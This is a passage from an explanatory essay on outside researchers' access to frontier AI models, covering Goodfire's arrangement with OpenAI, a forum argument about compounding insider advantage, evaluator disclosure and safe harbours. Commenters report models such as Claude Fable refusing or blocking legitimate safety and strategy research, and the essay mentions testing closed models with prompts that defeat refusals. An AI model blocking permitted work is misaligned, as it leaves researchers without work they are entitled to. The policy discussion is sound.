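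Goodfire is less independent than the other evaluators. OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz says the arrangement looks much like contract work. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI also explored buying Goodfire, which it describes as backed by Anthropic. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, which counts in its favour, but it still has reason to keep AI developers happy because it sells them its technology.

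The most useful results for unaffiliated researchers may be indirect. If OpenAI and Goodfire work out how to share internals safely, other companies could copy their methods. Outsiders could also use Goodfire's published findings to learn which mechanisms to look for in open models.

### Are outsiders falling behind?

In mid-2026, the LessWrong forum post *Model access for third-parties* argued that outside safety groups should make equal access to models one of their top priorities for the next 6 to 12 months. It warned of a growing gap between the models that company employees can use and those available to outsiders, including evaluators, grantmakers, academic labs, most MATS projects and external researchers pursuing ambitious interpretability.

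The post gives five possible causes of a gap. Companies might never release their best models, release them late, add safeguards that block legitimate work, charge too much or limit use, or keep techniques such as fine-tuning to themselves. The first two are the most serious, according to the post.

Its main argument is that a fixed delay could do more and more harm over time. Let $U(T)$ be how many times faster researchers work with the best internal model at time $T$, and let $\delta$ be the delay. The insiders' advantage is

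$$\frac{U(T)}{U(T-\delta)}$$

If $U$ grows exponentially, this ratio stays constant. If it grows faster than that, the ratio rises even though the delay stays the same. The post illustrates this with figures for software research from a forecast by the AI Futures group:

| Date in the forecast | Speed-up from the newest model | Speed-up from one three months older | Insiders' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
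| June 2028 | 2.8 | About 2, a guess | 1.4 |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 9 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 20 |

The numbers are only as reliable as the forecast, which assumes extraordinarily fast progress. According to the post, they probably overstate the gap, because many outsiders do work that AI would speed up less than it would speed up software research. If progress were slower than the forecast assumes, the insiders' advantage could still grow, but only if the speed-up grew faster than exponentially.

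This argument is about using models to speed up research, and equal access for that purpose wouldn't give anyone access to Claude's activations. One commenter considers access for studying the models themselves about as important. That access would require interfaces for internals and fine-tuning, and the ability to write the start of a model's reply.

The same commenter is optimistic that access will get easier. As companies grow and face more serious threats, they will want systems that stay secure even if an employee can't be trusted. An interface safe enough for an untrusted employee would also be easier to open to outsiders. This is plausible, but a company would still have to vet outsiders and worry about competitors.

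#### What did the commenters report?

The post predicted that safeguards wouldn't be a major obstacle, partly because its author hadn't seen outside safety researchers complain about refusals. Several commenters then made that complaint, but nobody in the discussion independently checked their personal accounts.

One researcher said that safeguards against cyberattacks had recently been "a huge issue" for their group's research on controlling AI systems, including with Claude Opus 4.8. They understood that the newer Claude Fable refused a broader range of work. Another, from the research organisation Forethought, reported frequent blocks during about five days of using Fable for strategy research, including reviewing documents. They suspected that biology filters had caused some of the blocks. These reports show that the problem exists but not how common it is, because people whose work has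 gone smoothly have less reason to comment.

The discussion then turned to whether evaluators could say what access they had. A METR employee wrote that, as far as they knew, METR had publicly described its access only for models whose evaluations it had already published. They added that working permanently under Fable's safeguards would make METR less able to measure how well models do AI research. They thought METR would normally raise problems in its report on a model, but said they were partly guessing, since their job is developing methods. A commenter who spoke about Apollo Research's position said Apollo had no access to Fable without its strict filters on AI research.

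Some commenters defended silence about special access, arguing that hackers could target an evaluator known to have it. They also said other groups might pester the company for the same terms, making it less willing to grant them. One critic replied that a company can easily refuse such requests and that safety organisations were making the companies' arguments for them. The critic's position is stronger when the question is whether safeguards apply to a publicly released model, because confirming that they do gives a hacker nothing to steal. But an evaluator that says it has an unrestricted model does reveal something valuable.

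The agreements signed since then deal with part of this problem. Apollo Research can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI, and METR can describe what Anthropic removes from its reports, so readers will know more about what these evaluators couldn't check. The agreements don't help independent researchers whose ordinary accounts run into the same safeguards.

### A safe harbour for good-faith research

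A researcher who tests a closed model's safeguards may be breaking the company's rules, even if they intend to report what they find. They could lose their account and possibly face legal action. A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from these consequences if they meet certain conditions.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that policymakers and developers create targeted safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing. Auditors would have to follow established best practices, and anyone harmed by careless testing must still be able to hold somebody liable.

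A safe harbour would help interpretability researchers most when they check a finding from an open model on a closed one, for instance by sending Claude prompts that defeat the open model's refusals. It could protect researchers who have no close contact at Anthropic to request an exemption for them.

Whether a safe harbour covered independent researchers would depend on how lawmakers and companies define good practice. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors, and a safe harbour limited to accredited organisations would exclude most individuals. One person could more easily meet simple requirements, such as testing only their own account, avoiding other people's data and reporting serious flaws privately first.

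A safe harbour protects what researchers do with the access they already have. It wouldn't require a company to provide any activations, so researchers would still need Anthropic's agreement to run the patching experiment on Claude.
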